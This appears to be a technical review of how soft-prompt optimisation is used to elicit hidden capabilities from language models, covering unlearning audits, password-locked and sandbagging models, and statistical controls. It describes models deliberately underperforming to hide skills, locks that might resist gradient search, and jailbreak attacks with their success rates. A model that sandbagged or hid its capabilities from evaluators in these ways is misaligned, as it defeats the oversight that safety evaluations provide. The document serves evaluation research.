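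It is harder to say how much knowledge these scores represent. A reply can share many words with the reference answer and still get the key fact wrong. The paper defines its cumulative ROUGE score as the lowest over all attempts, although its aim of finding the worst leak calls for the highest, so it is unclear how generous the scoring was. The TOFU results also lack a control model that had never seen the invented authors. Such a model would have shown how far a soft prompt can raise the score when there is no knowledge to recover.

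The same paper found that shared soft prompts made the tested models comply with most of the harmful requests, including ones the search had not used.

### What later unlearning tests added

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, included a model with no TOFU training. They gave the search the full answer to each question as its target and recorded how many vectors it needed to make the model output that answer. Llama 2 needed an average of 3.07 vectors without TOFU training, 2.95 after training on TOFU, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after seven kinds of unlearning. None of the differences was statistically significant. In another test, a single vector made a model output 150 random characters, which it could not have memorised.

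A search that succeeds whether or not the knowledge is present cannot show whether unlearning worked. Chen and colleagues conclude that soft prompts are too powerful for this purpose. Their result rules out the simplest test an evaluator might run, which is to train a prompt on one question with the answer as the target. It does not refute the Harry Potter result, where the targets left out the answers and a shared prompt worked on new questions.

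In the same study, the prompts needed about three vectors when each search was limited to 3,000 steps, but one or two were enough for every answer when the limit was 10,000. Some searches for random strings got stuck, and the researchers restarted them with new random starting values, at most ten times per string. An evaluator who ran each search only once, with the 3,000-step limit, would have recorded failures where a suitable prompt existed.

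Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, made the broadest comparison of attacks that includes optimised embeddings. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology, then tried 11 attacks on the resulting models. Five were text prompts. Of the other six, one changed the input embeddings using a method based on that of Schwinn and colleagues, one changed the activations, one removed some weights, and three fine-tuned the model in different ways. Each attack had to work for any question, so it could not succeed by forcing one particular answer.

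The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. The best version from each unlearning method scored between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The best text attack on each of these versions raised accuracy to between 27% and 39%. The best of the other six attacks raised it to between 36% and 71%, and fine-tuning was especially effective. For a model unlearned with a method called ELM, the best text attack raised accuracy from 24% to 38%, while the best of the other attacks raised it to 71%, fully recovering the original accuracy.

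Two of the three fine-tuning attacks trained on biology papers, while the embedding attack trained on 64 multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught some of the biology again, so this comparison does not prove that fine-tuning is better at finding hidden knowledge. But Che and colleagues report that they could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, and so little training is unlikely to have taught a whole field from nothing.

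The original model, which had not been made to forget anything, serves as a control. The best text attack still raised its accuracy from 70% to 75%, so an evaluator should expect a small gain from optimisation even on a model with nothing deliberately hidden.

The embedding attack tended to succeed on the same models as the text attacks, so a suite could also use it to predict which models are likely to be vulnerable to untried text prompts. Fine-tuning was a more conservative predictor because it was generally more successful than the best text attack.

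### Skills locked behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the capability. In a test of French vocabulary, for example, the prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional but could not include a French dictionary. The capability is hidden from an evaluator who does not know any prompt that works.

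To create such a capability, they trained a strong model on two kinds of example:

$$D_{\mathrm{lock}}=\{(x,y): y\sim\pi^{\mathrm{weak}}(x)\}\;\cup\;\{(\mathrm{pwd}+x+\mathrm{pwd},\,y): y\sim\pi^{\mathrm{strong}}(x)\}$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $\pi^{\mathrm{weak}}$ and $\pi^{\mathrm{strong}}$ are a weak and a strong model that supply the answers, and pwd is the password. Without the password, the trained model imitates the weak one. The experimenter can measure its real ability by adding the password, then remove the password and ask someone else to recover the skill. If $A_0$ is the score without the password, $A_{\mathrm{pwd}}$ the score with it and $A$ the score after elicitation, the recovered share of the gap is

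$$r=\frac{A-A_0}{A_{\mathrm{pwd}}-A_0}$$

For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the skill. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter contains much less information than a worked solution. Fine-tuning on one subject also helped recover skill in others, and in some cases fine-tuning on one skill helped recover another that was locked with a different password.

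Reinforcement learning based only on whether each answer was right or wrong was less reliable. It recovered most of the programming skill when the locked model already gave a fair number of correct answers. It did poorly on mathematics because a locked model imitating a very weak model almost never produced a correct solution to reinforce.

Greenblatt and colleagues did not include soft prompts in their main experiments. They also warn that their models are poorly suited to testing prompt-based methods, because they made no special effort to stop clever prompts from breaking the lock. A successful soft-prompt search on one of these models might show only that the lock was weak.

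In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made hidden capabilities harder to recover by using circuit-breaking, a safety technique that disrupts the internal representations a model needs to produce an unwanted output. They compared text prompts, activation steering (adding vectors inside the network) and fine-tuning, but did not test soft prompts. Text prompts recovered hidden answers to multiple-choice questions from both ordinary password-locked models and circuit-broken ones, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's skill. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the necessary access.

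Later work complicates that ranking. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried several methods on the same kinds of locked models, built from a base and an instruction-tuned version of Mistral:

| Accuracy after elicitation (%) | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
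|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter writes the start of the reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training of selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Text prompts did much better than ordinary fine-tuning on the password-locked models, probably because the fine-tuning used only a few correct answers. Greenblatt and colleagues had already found that recovering multiple-choice skills takes hundreds. Results also varied widely between runs. Full fine-tuning on the password-locked base model had a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 17 points.

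The methods ranked differently when Niyigaba and colleagues instructed a model to perform badly. On a general knowledge test, Mistral-24B scored 68% after full fine-tuning but only 16% when given five worked examples, less than the 24% it scored with no elicitation. The best method therefore depends on what is suppressing the skill, and an evaluator usually doesn't know that in advance.

The poor result for steering also depended on how the researchers did it. *Reference-grafting* moves activations along one direction towards a value taken from a reference. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that this method matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two publicly released Mistral models, but only 44% on a version of Gemma. Random directions recovered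 almost nothing. The failure of one steering method was therefore poor evidence about steering in general, and the same caution applies when one method of searching for soft prompts fails.

None of these comparisons includes soft prompts. However, an evaluator could copy the embeddings of a successful text prompt with five worked examples into a soft prompt, and the model would behave in the same way. So a soft prompt that brings the password-locked base model to about 58% must exist, but it is untested whether gradient descent would find one as good from an ordinary starting point. No text prompt worked for the circuit-broken model's programming skill, so it is unclear whether a successful soft prompt exists there.

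### An audit without the password

In practice, an evaluator doesn't know which models have a lock. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied this harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. A red team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The other three were harmless but had been given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. A blue team had to find the sandbagging models.

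In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours and could read transcripts, write prompts and examine activations, but it could not train the models or use gradients. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly labeling all three harmless ones as sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations. It classified two of the five correctly.

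Training was much better at recovering the skill than at revealing which models had hidden it. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a rise in score did not prove that a model had been underperforming. Training on a task other than the sandbagged one did not work. If soft prompts behave the same way, an evaluator has to search with items from the task in question, and a failed search with merely similar items is little evidence that the model lacks the skill.

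Taylor and colleagues do not list soft prompts among their techniques. Their setup would suit a direct comparison, in which the evaluator trains a soft prompt on the same single demonstration and scores it on the remaining questions. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

### Whether a model can hide from gradient descent

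Nordby argues that a model built by gradient descent cannot hide its workings from soft prompts, and the argument applies even to deliberate underperformance. A model might recognise a test and answer wrongly on purpose, but the recognition and the choice of answer are both computations that the gradient passes through. The search can therefore look for input that switches them off, even if the evaluator does not know they exist.

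The size of the search space also supports the argument, because a password that unlocks the model is one of the points the search could reach, and many other vectors may unlock it too.

However, the argument moves from gradients on weights to gradients on inputs, and these can be very different. Suppose one part of a network works out the right answer, and a single weight $w$ connects it to the output. Let $h(P)$ be the strength of the answer inside the network when the soft prompt is $P$. The output is then

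$$o=w\,h(P)$$

and its two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial P}=w\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial P},\qquad \frac{\partial o}{\partial w}=h(P)$$

If fine-tuning has set $w$ to zero, the gradient on the soft prompt is zero for every $P$, and a soft-prompt search would correctly find that no input can make the answer appear. But the gradient on the weight is still $h(P)$, which may be large, so anyone with access to the weights could restore the answer with one step of fine-tuning.

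Gradient descent can also stall when a good prompt does exist. Suppose now that a gate controls the connection, so that

$$o=\sigma\big(z(P)\big)\,h(P),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The gate is open when $z$ is large and closed when $z$ is very negative. The password might raise $z$ to 5, which opens the gate almost fully. If $z$ is −20 at the start of the search, the slope of the gate is about two billionths, so moving towards the password barely changes the loss. Signed gradient descent ignores the size of the gradient, but it may not help, because other parts of the network affect the same numbers in the soft prompt and their much larger gradients would determine the sign.

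Real networks have many overlapping paths, and ordinary training may not produce gates this sharp. Fine-tuning opens most password locks easily, which suggests that those locks are shallow. But Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models that had the lock from the beginning, and these needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that received it later through fine-tuning. A lock that develops during pre-training could therefore be harder to open than the ones researchers usually test.

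Nordby acknowledges a version of this problem. He doubts that a model with a current architecture could keep predicting text worse than it can throughout pre-training, because the training would remove whatever caused the poor predictions. But he adds that any mechanism that did survive pre-training might also resist soft-prompt optimisation. The argument is therefore least reliable for a model that has learned to resist gradient descent, the kind an evaluator would most want to catch.

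He has also proposed, in an online comment, a contest that could test the argument. One side fine-tunes a model to produce a behaviour on some of its inputs, and the other tries to elicit that behaviour with soft prompts. He thinks that if fine-tuning can install a behaviour that soft prompts cannot elicit, this would seriously weaken the case for using them in dangerous-capability evaluations. If groups of large soft prompts always succeed after some tuning of their settings, evaluators would have more reason to trust them.

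Password-locked models could be used in this contest with little change. The fine-tuning side locks a skill and uses the password to confirm that the model still has it, and the searching side gets the model but not the password. The circuit-broken model's programming skill would be a good first target, since text prompts have already failed to elicit it.

A single lock that withstands a well-resourced search would disprove the claim that soft prompts can always uncover hidden capabilities, whereas a series of successes would only limit how often the search misses locks of the kinds tested. After 30 successes in 30 independent trials, for example, the true miss rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. The kinds tested also might not include a lock chosen by a developer who wanted to deceive evaluators, or some other form of suppression produced by training.

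### What a failed search allows an evaluator to conclude

On its own, a failed search shows only that the settings tried did not work. To conclude anything about the model, an evaluator needs an estimate of how often the same search misses a skill that is present.

Let $p$ be the probability she gave to the skill before the search, and $m$ the miss rate. If the search never reports a skill that is absent, the probability after a failed search is

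$$\Pr(\text{skill}\mid\text{failure})=\frac{p\,m}{p\,m+1-p}$$

Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% probability that a model has a hidden skill, and her search finds nothing. If the search misses one hidden skill in ten, the probability falls to 2.4%. If it misses half, the probability falls only to 11%, and if it misses nine in ten, to 18%. How much a failed search should reassure her therefore depends on the miss rate $m$, which no published study appears to have measured for soft prompts on password-locked models.

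An evaluator can roughly estimate how often her search finds hidden skills. She takes copies of the target model, locks a harmless skill of similar difficulty behind a password in each one, and checks with the password that the skill survived. A colleague who doesn't know the passwords then runs the planned search on every copy. If the search recovers few of the planted skills, finding nothing in the real target is only weak evidence that nothing is hidden there, and she should improve the search before using it. If it recovers nearly all of them, finding nothing is meaningful evidence, at least against suppression that resembles the planted locks.

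Fine-tuning can provide a second check. If a short fine-tuning run on correct demonstrations also fails, the evidence that the skill is absent is considerably stronger, although fine-tuning can also fail because there were too few demonstrations. If fine-tuning succeeds where the soft prompt failed, the search may have missed a prompt that works, the skill may be disconnected from the input, as in the example with the zero weight, or the fine-tuning may have taught the skill.

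It matters less which explanation is right if the developer plans to publish the weights. For a model that users can access only through text, the first explanation is the dangerous one, because some of the prompts that the search missed might be ordinary text. The evaluator should then search again with different settings before treating the failed search as evidence of safety.

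## Telling elicitation apart from teaching

When a search succeeds, the skill that the model seems to show may come from the soft prompt, which was trained on examples of the task. A soft prompt of ten vectors, each with 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits, holds 655,360 bits. An answer key to 1,000 four-option questions needs two bits per question, or 2,000 bits in total, which is about 0.3% of that space. Freezing the model's weights does not prevent this, because the key would be in the input.

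### How much a soft prompt can store in practice

Information stored in a vector matters only if the model can read it back. Kuratov and colleagues got Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce 1,568 tokens from one vector, but those tokens were ordinary prose, some of which a language model can guess. They therefore also tested texts made of words drawn at random from a list of 100,000, and the model still reproduced up to 792 tokens from a single vector. The model could not have learned the order of these words in training, so the vector must have contained it. Fan fiction published after the models' release gave almost the same results as old books that the models had probably seen.

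On average, one vector reduced the model's uncertainty about a random text by roughly 4,500 bits, which is 7% of the vector's nominal 65,536 bits but more than twice the size of the answer key. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16.

Reciting a text is easier than using an answer key, since the model always produces the same tokens in the same order. Kuratov and colleagues also supplied the correct earlier tokens when they measured accuracy. To use a key, the model would have to find the entry that matches the question, which these experiments did not test. A soft prompt may therefore hold fewer usable answers than the 4,500-bit figure suggests, but an evaluator can't dismiss the objection just because her prompt is short.

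### Why a prompt may select a skill but fail to teach one

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, argue that prompts are badly suited to teaching. Their argument concerns attention, the step in which a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) moves information between positions in its input. Each layer has one or more attention heads. In a single head, position $i$ gives position $j$ the weight

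$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(x_i^\top H x_j)}{\sum_{r=1}^{p}\exp(x_i^\top H x_r)}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors at the two positions, $p$ is the number of positions and $H$ is a learned matrix. The formula leaves out a scaling constant. The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum $t_i=\sum_j A_{ij}W_V x_j$, where $W_V$ is another learned matrix.

Now put one soft-prompt vector $s$ in front of the task. The numerator for position $j$ does not contain $s$, so it stays the same, and only the denominator grows. If $a_i$ is the share of its attention that position $i$ now gives to $s$, the new weights and output are

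$$A'_{ij}=(1-a_i)\,A_{ij},\qquad t'_i=a_i W_V s+(1-a_i)\,t_i$$

Suppose a word's attention weights on three other words are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the soft prompt then takes half of its attention. The weights fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, in the same proportions, and the output moves towards $W_V s$, a direction that does not depend on the task text. Retraining can change $H$ so that the word attends most to a different word, but a prompt can't do that in this layer.

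Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers that they trained themselves. They used prefix tuning, which inserts trained vectors at every layer:

| What the model had learned | What the prefix had to produce | With a prefix | With trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting digits in ascending order | Descending order | 0% | 85% (full retraining) |
| Four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1, adding 2 | One of the four | 90–98% | High (full retraining) |
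| The same four tasks, 40-layer model | Sorting up, then adding 1 | 93% | Not given |
| The same four tasks, 4-layer model | Counting how often each digit occurs | 0% | 92% (LoRA) |

Without a prefix, the model in the second row chose among its four tasks more or less at random and got each right about a quarter of the time. The prefix specified which task to do. In the last row, LoRA and the prefix had the same number of trainable parameters, so the prefix did not fail because it had too few. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can draw out or combine existing skills but cannot teach one that needs new attention patterns.

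The first two rows apply directly to soft prompts, because a prefix and a soft prompt are practically the same in a one-layer model. In deeper models a prefix is more powerful, so a soft prompt is likely to fail where a prefix fails, but it may also fail where a prefix succeeds.

The proof is narrower than the conclusion. In the second layer, the positions already contain the bias that the soft prompt added in the first, so attention among the task's tokens can shift. Petrov and colleagues show that these shifts are more limited than those from retraining, but they leave open how far the limits apply to large language models. The argument also may not cover soft prompts placed after the task. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of real language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. This disagreement may be partly about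 definitions, since attention that moves from the task to the prefix changes the overall pattern even if the proportions among the task's tokens stay the same.

Petrov and colleagues also built a transformer by hand in which a single vector can specify the response to every possible one-token input. They set this case aside because real models learn from ordinary tokens and do not behave like lookup tables. The random-word experiments weaken that argument, because they showed that ordinary pretrained models can produce arbitrary text from one vector.

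### Prompts as universal approximators

The same researchers later reached what looks like the opposite result. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a suitable prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function. In his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) recounts that he had been looking for two functions that no prompt could get out of the same transformer. He found none, and made quick progress once he tried to prove the reverse.

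The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of attention. A prompt can't change the proportions in which the task's tokens attend to one another, but it can determine how they attend to the prompt. In the second proof, each input attends most to the prompt vectors that resemble it, and those vectors contain the right outputs. Greater precision requires a longer prompt but not a larger model.

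Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show how little the model has to contribute. Their network is a single attention layer with random weights and no training at all. With the right soft prompt, it imitates a standard statistical method, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x,x_i)}$$

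The estimator stores example inputs $x_i$ with their outputs $y_i$. For a new input $x$, it averages the stored outputs, weighting each by a function $K$ that is largest for examples close to $x$. The network does the averaging, and everything specific to the task comes from the prompt.

These proofs undermine the simplest argument for soft prompts, that a success shows what the unaltered model can do in response to some input. *Ask, and it shall be given* goes further, proving that one fixed transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt. By the simple argument, that transformer would already have every capability. Evaluators therefore need the stricter definition of Greenblatt and colleagues, under which the prompt must not itself supply the capability.

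The theorems are less informative about what a search will do to a real model. They show that suitable weights and prompts exist, and Hsu and Lai computed their prompts directly instead of finding them by gradient descent. Petrov notes that the proofs in his thesis ignore rounding errors and common components such as normalisation layers. He also leaves open whether models trained on internet text are universal in this sense.

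### What a short search changed in benchmark scores

Erkan and colleagues tried to avoid teaching by keeping the search short. Across 7 models and 7 datasets, they trained 10 vectors for 80 steps on about 640 examples, roughly eight per step. For a model with seven billion parameters, the vectors add up to 0.0006% of the parameter count and take about a minute and a half to train. They trained the vectors on each benchmark's training questions and measured scores on its test questions.

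The knowledge and format scores are calculated differently for multiple-choice and open-ended questions. On multiple-choice questions, the knowledge score takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, regardless of the text it writes. The format score checks whether that text exactly matches one of the options. On open-ended questions, another language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the right answer appears anywhere in the response and, separately, whether the response has the required form.

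Format-following rose to between 90% and 100% after about 40 steps on multiple-choice tasks and 80 on open-ended ones, while knowledge accuracy stayed flat. Soft prompts produced significantly higher benchmark scores than ordinary prompts, including prompts with three worked examples, and even post-trained models could benefit. Ranking base models by their soft-prompt scores also gave an order closer to that of their post-trained versions. With ordinary prompts, many base models scored near zero and the software sorted ties alphabetically, so part of the agreement between the base and post-trained rankings came from alphabetical order.

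How the team chose the stopping step weakens the evidence somewhat. According to Erkan's post, they chose step 80 to get the most format-following without a gain in knowledge, so the flat knowledge score at that step is partly a result of the selection. This matters little if the score was also flat at every earlier step, as the post reports. But the post does not say whether the curves came from training or test questions, or what happened in longer runs. An evaluator who uses the same stopping step should check it on questions left out of the final score.

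The scoring of open-ended answers could also hide a small gain. A base model that rambles may mention the right answer by luck and get credit for it. If the soft prompt makes the model stop after one answer, it loses these lucky hits, and that loss could offset a real increase in knowledge.

The flat score also means that the search brought out no knowledge beyond what the model already showed when format did not count. If a model is concealing knowledge, the evaluator wants the knowledge score to rise. But if it does rise, she cannot determine with Erkan and colleagues' method whether the search revealed that knowledge or taught it.

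Measuring format first is still worthwhile. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that 4 of 10 models mishandled a placeholder in the answer template of CyberMetric, a cybersecurity benchmark. Two of them returned mostly empty text. All four gave valid answers once the researchers deleted the placeholder. A soft prompt might have repaired the same fault, and without a separate knowledge score, an evaluator could have reported the improvement as a hidden cyber skill.

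### Controls for leakage and learning

Scoring on held-out items rules out a soft prompt that has only stored the answers to the search items, provided the held-out items differ in content. If two differently worded questions depend on the same fact, a soft prompt that stores the fact will answer both. A prompt that works like the Nadaraya-Watson estimator would also do well on any held-out item that resembles a stored one. The evaluator should therefore split the items by fact, source or type of problem rather than purely at random.

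A stricter control is to keep the answers out of the targets, as Schwinn and colleagues did in their Harry Potter test. Rewarding correct answers is less safe than targeting neutral openings, because each pass or fail gives the search up to one bit of information about the answers, and a search may make thousands of attempts.

Random-label tasks measure how much the search can learn without any help from the model's knowledge. They come from research with probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A probe may succeed because the activations contain the property or because the probe has learned it from the training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore designed tasks that only the probe itself could learn. *Designing and Contextualising Probes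 for African Languages* (2025) describes the recipe: give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, then relabel the whole text accordingly, so that "walk" might be an adjective wherever it occurs. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Trained prompts need the same control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses prefix tuning instead of an ordinary probe, and acknowledges that the prefix may learn the task on its own.

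In a capability test, the result depends on whether random labels are assigned to individual questions or to whole topics. If each question gets its own random answer, the score on held-out questions will be at chance whatever the prompt does. The score on the search items is then more informative, because it measures how many arbitrary answers can be stored in the prompt. If each topic gets a random answer, the rule also applies to new questions, so the held-out score measures how easily the search can teach a simple association.

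*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such tasks are too unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so memorisation is the best strategy. Researchers can answer part of this objection by designing the labels to test for a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted which internal states from a chain of reasoning would lead to success when researchers patched them into the model. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes still scored higher than this control by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and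 1 is perfect, so they had used more than position.

Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model, with random weights, shows whether the target's training mattered. In *Probing via Prompting*, prefixes on an untrained GPT-2 barely did better than always giving the most common label. Even that was much better than chance, so the prefixes had apparently learned from the training data which label was most common. Passing this control does not rule out teaching, because a trained model may be able to follow a new rule that a random network can't. A more informative comparison is a model with similar general ability that lacks the skill, such as an earlier checkpoint or a model whose training data left out the subject. Chen and colleagues included a control of this kind, a model with no TOFU training.

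Limiting the number of vectors and steps makes it harder for the search to teach the model a new skill. *Towards Infinite-Long Prefix in Transformer* (2024) summarises many earlier studies as a scaling law in which a longer prefix lets a model fit a larger dataset and master a more complicated skill. But a single vector can store thousands of bits, so limiting length alone does little to prevent teaching. Limiting steps probably helps more, since a search that uses each example only once has little chance to memorise it. Both limits also make the search more likely to miss a skill the model already has.

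Sun and colleagues' random projection computes the whole soft prompt from a short list of numbers, which could set a firmer limit on how much information the prompt can carry. A list of 100 numbers at 16 bits each holds 1,600 bits, too few for a complete answer key to 1,000 four-option questions, however many vectors the model receives. This use of the projection is a proposal, and a search restricted this way might fail to find a good prompt.

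### The controls applied to one result

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model knows more toxicology than it shows. She has four-option questions about many substances and divides them so that some substances appear only in the final test. These are her hypothetical results:

| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best text prompt, written answers | 31% |
| Best text prompt, most probable option | 33% |
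| Soft prompt, new questions about substances in the search | 74% |
| Soft prompt, other substances | 63% |
| Soft prompt trained only to produce "The answer is", other substances | 52% |
| Soft prompt trained on a random answer for each substance, scored on new questions against those random answers | 38% |
| Same search on an earlier checkpoint without toxicology texts, other substances | 34% |
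| Soft prompt computed from 100 numbers and trained for 80 steps, other substances | 58% |

Format explains little of the gain, because the text prompt scores only two points higher when the evaluator ignores the written answer. The soft prompt scores 11 points lower on substances that were not in the search, so it may have stored some facts about the ones that were. The result with random answers supports this explanation, because the search learned enough arbitrary associations to score 38%, compared with 25% for guessing.

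The remaining gain is harder to attribute to the search. The earlier checkpoint scored 34% after the same training, so the examples alone were not enough to teach the subject to a similar model. Even with no answers in its targets, the search raised the target model's score to 52%. The evaluator can reasonably report that the model answers at least about half of such questions from its own knowledge, and probably closer to 60%, but she should not report 74%.

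If the earlier checkpoint had scored 60%, the result would have been ambiguous, because the search might have taught both models or the checkpoint might have learned toxicology from general texts. The evaluator would then have had to rely on the search without answers, or find a comparison model whose training data she knew better.

### How sharp the line is

The sorting experiments make the difference between eliciting and teaching look sharp, with at least 90% accuracy on tasks the model had learned and 0% on a task it had not. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, draw a similar boundary with probability theory. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor that has met many tasks and uses its input to infer which one it now faces. In this view, with $\tau$ standing for a task,

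$$p(y\mid x,P)=\sum_{\tau}p(\tau\mid x,P)\;p(y\mid x,\tau)$$

The prompt $P$ changes the probability the model assigns to each task, but not how the model performs it. If training gave a task zero probability, no evidence in the prompt can raise it, and only changing the weights can. This may not fully hold for soft prompts, because their vectors can be unlike any input the model was trained on.

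By the same formula, singling out a task that has probability $q$ before the prompt takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. Each of the four equally likely tasks in the experiments by Petrov and colleagues takes two bits, and a behaviour with a probability of one in a million takes about 20. An answer key to 1,000 four-option questions takes 2,000 bits. A prompt that conveys 20 bits can do little more than select a behaviour, and one that conveys 2,000 may be supplying the answers, but there is no definite threshold between the two.

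Many cases fall between elicitation and teaching. The model that sorted digits and then added one had never seen that combination, so the prefix combined skills the model already had. Translation is a more realistic example. In 2023, Petrov and colleagues predicted that prompting could not make a model translate into a language it had never seen, however many example translations the prompt contained. Petrov's thesis cites later work in which large commercial models came close to human performance in translating Kalamang, a language with a single grammar book, when the prompt included parts of that book. A follow-up study found that the models relied on the book's example translations and made little effective use of its grammar. The models were applying an ability they already had to vocabulary that came largely from the prompt.

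For a decision about releasing a model, the most important question is where the hazardous facts come from. If a toxicology prompt works because it contains those facts, whoever trained the prompt already had them, and the model adds little to the danger. If a short signal is enough and the facts come from the weights, the same prompt could give them to someone who didn't have them. An evaluator can get evidence about the source by repeating the restricted search with lists of different lengths. A high score on unfamiliar substances from a list of 10 numbers, or 160 bits, would point strongly to the weights. If the score rises only with thousands of numbers, the source remains in doubt.

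## Baselines, selection effects and grading errors

Even if the controls show that a soft prompt taught the model nothing, the model's score can be too high because it had many attempts at each task, the evaluator kept the best of many searches, or the grader accepted wrong answers. Tests with text prompts have the same problems.

### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model can fail a task once and solve it on the next try. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $k$ tries is

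$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a constant 2% chance of success per try has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries and an 87% chance in 100 tries.

Whether one success in 100 attempts should count depends on what a user could do with it. Someone who wants a working program can run all 100 and keep the one that works, but someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one gains very little. Counting a single success as a pass makes multiple-choice scores meaningless, since a model guessing among four options would choose the right one at least once in ten tries 94% of the time.

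The formula can also mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose 100 tasks have an average success rate of 2% per try. If every task has a 2% chance, the model solves about 87 of them within 100 tries per task. If the model always succeeds on two tasks and never on the other 98, it solves two, however often it tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the success probability as unknown and uses a beta-binomial model, which lets that probability vary.

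Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) saw this effect in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, when they gave Llama 2 chat models 100 harmful requests under 49 sampling settings. The average success rate of a single try stayed near 20% except in the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because requests with almost no chance of success gained a small one.

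### A fair comparison with text prompts

Chouldechova and colleagues also criticise an earlier comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. The first score was based on the best of 392 replies to each request, while the second was based on a single reply. A 1% chance of success per reply would give a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the scores don't show which attack was better.

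The formula rises with $p$ for any fixed $k$, so if a text prompt and a soft prompt get the same number of tries at a task, the one more likely to succeed at least once is also more likely to succeed on each try. This no longer follows if they get different numbers of tries, because a prompt with a 2% chance per try would score 2% with one try and 87% with 100. The text baseline must therefore get as many tries per task as the soft prompt. In the Harry Potter test by Schwinn and colleagues, plain resampling did slightly better than the best soft prompts when both had 100 tries and only the final layer counted.

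Reporting a single value of $k$ can still mislead. Suppose a text prompt always solves the same 20 of 100 tasks, and a soft prompt has a 2% chance of solving any task on each try. With one try per task, the text prompt solves 20 tasks and the soft prompt about 2. With 100 tries per task, the text prompt still solves 20, but the soft prompt solves about 87. The evaluator should report the score for one try and for at least one larger number of tries.

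The text prompts also need comparable tuning. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting models to comply with requests they should refuse. On Vicuna, an open model, repeatedly rewriting the request succeeded for 64% of requests and embedding it in layers of fiction succeeded for 32%. When the researchers cut the rewriting method from five parallel searches to one and allowed the fiction method five replies instead of one, rewriting fell to 16% and fiction rose to 66%.

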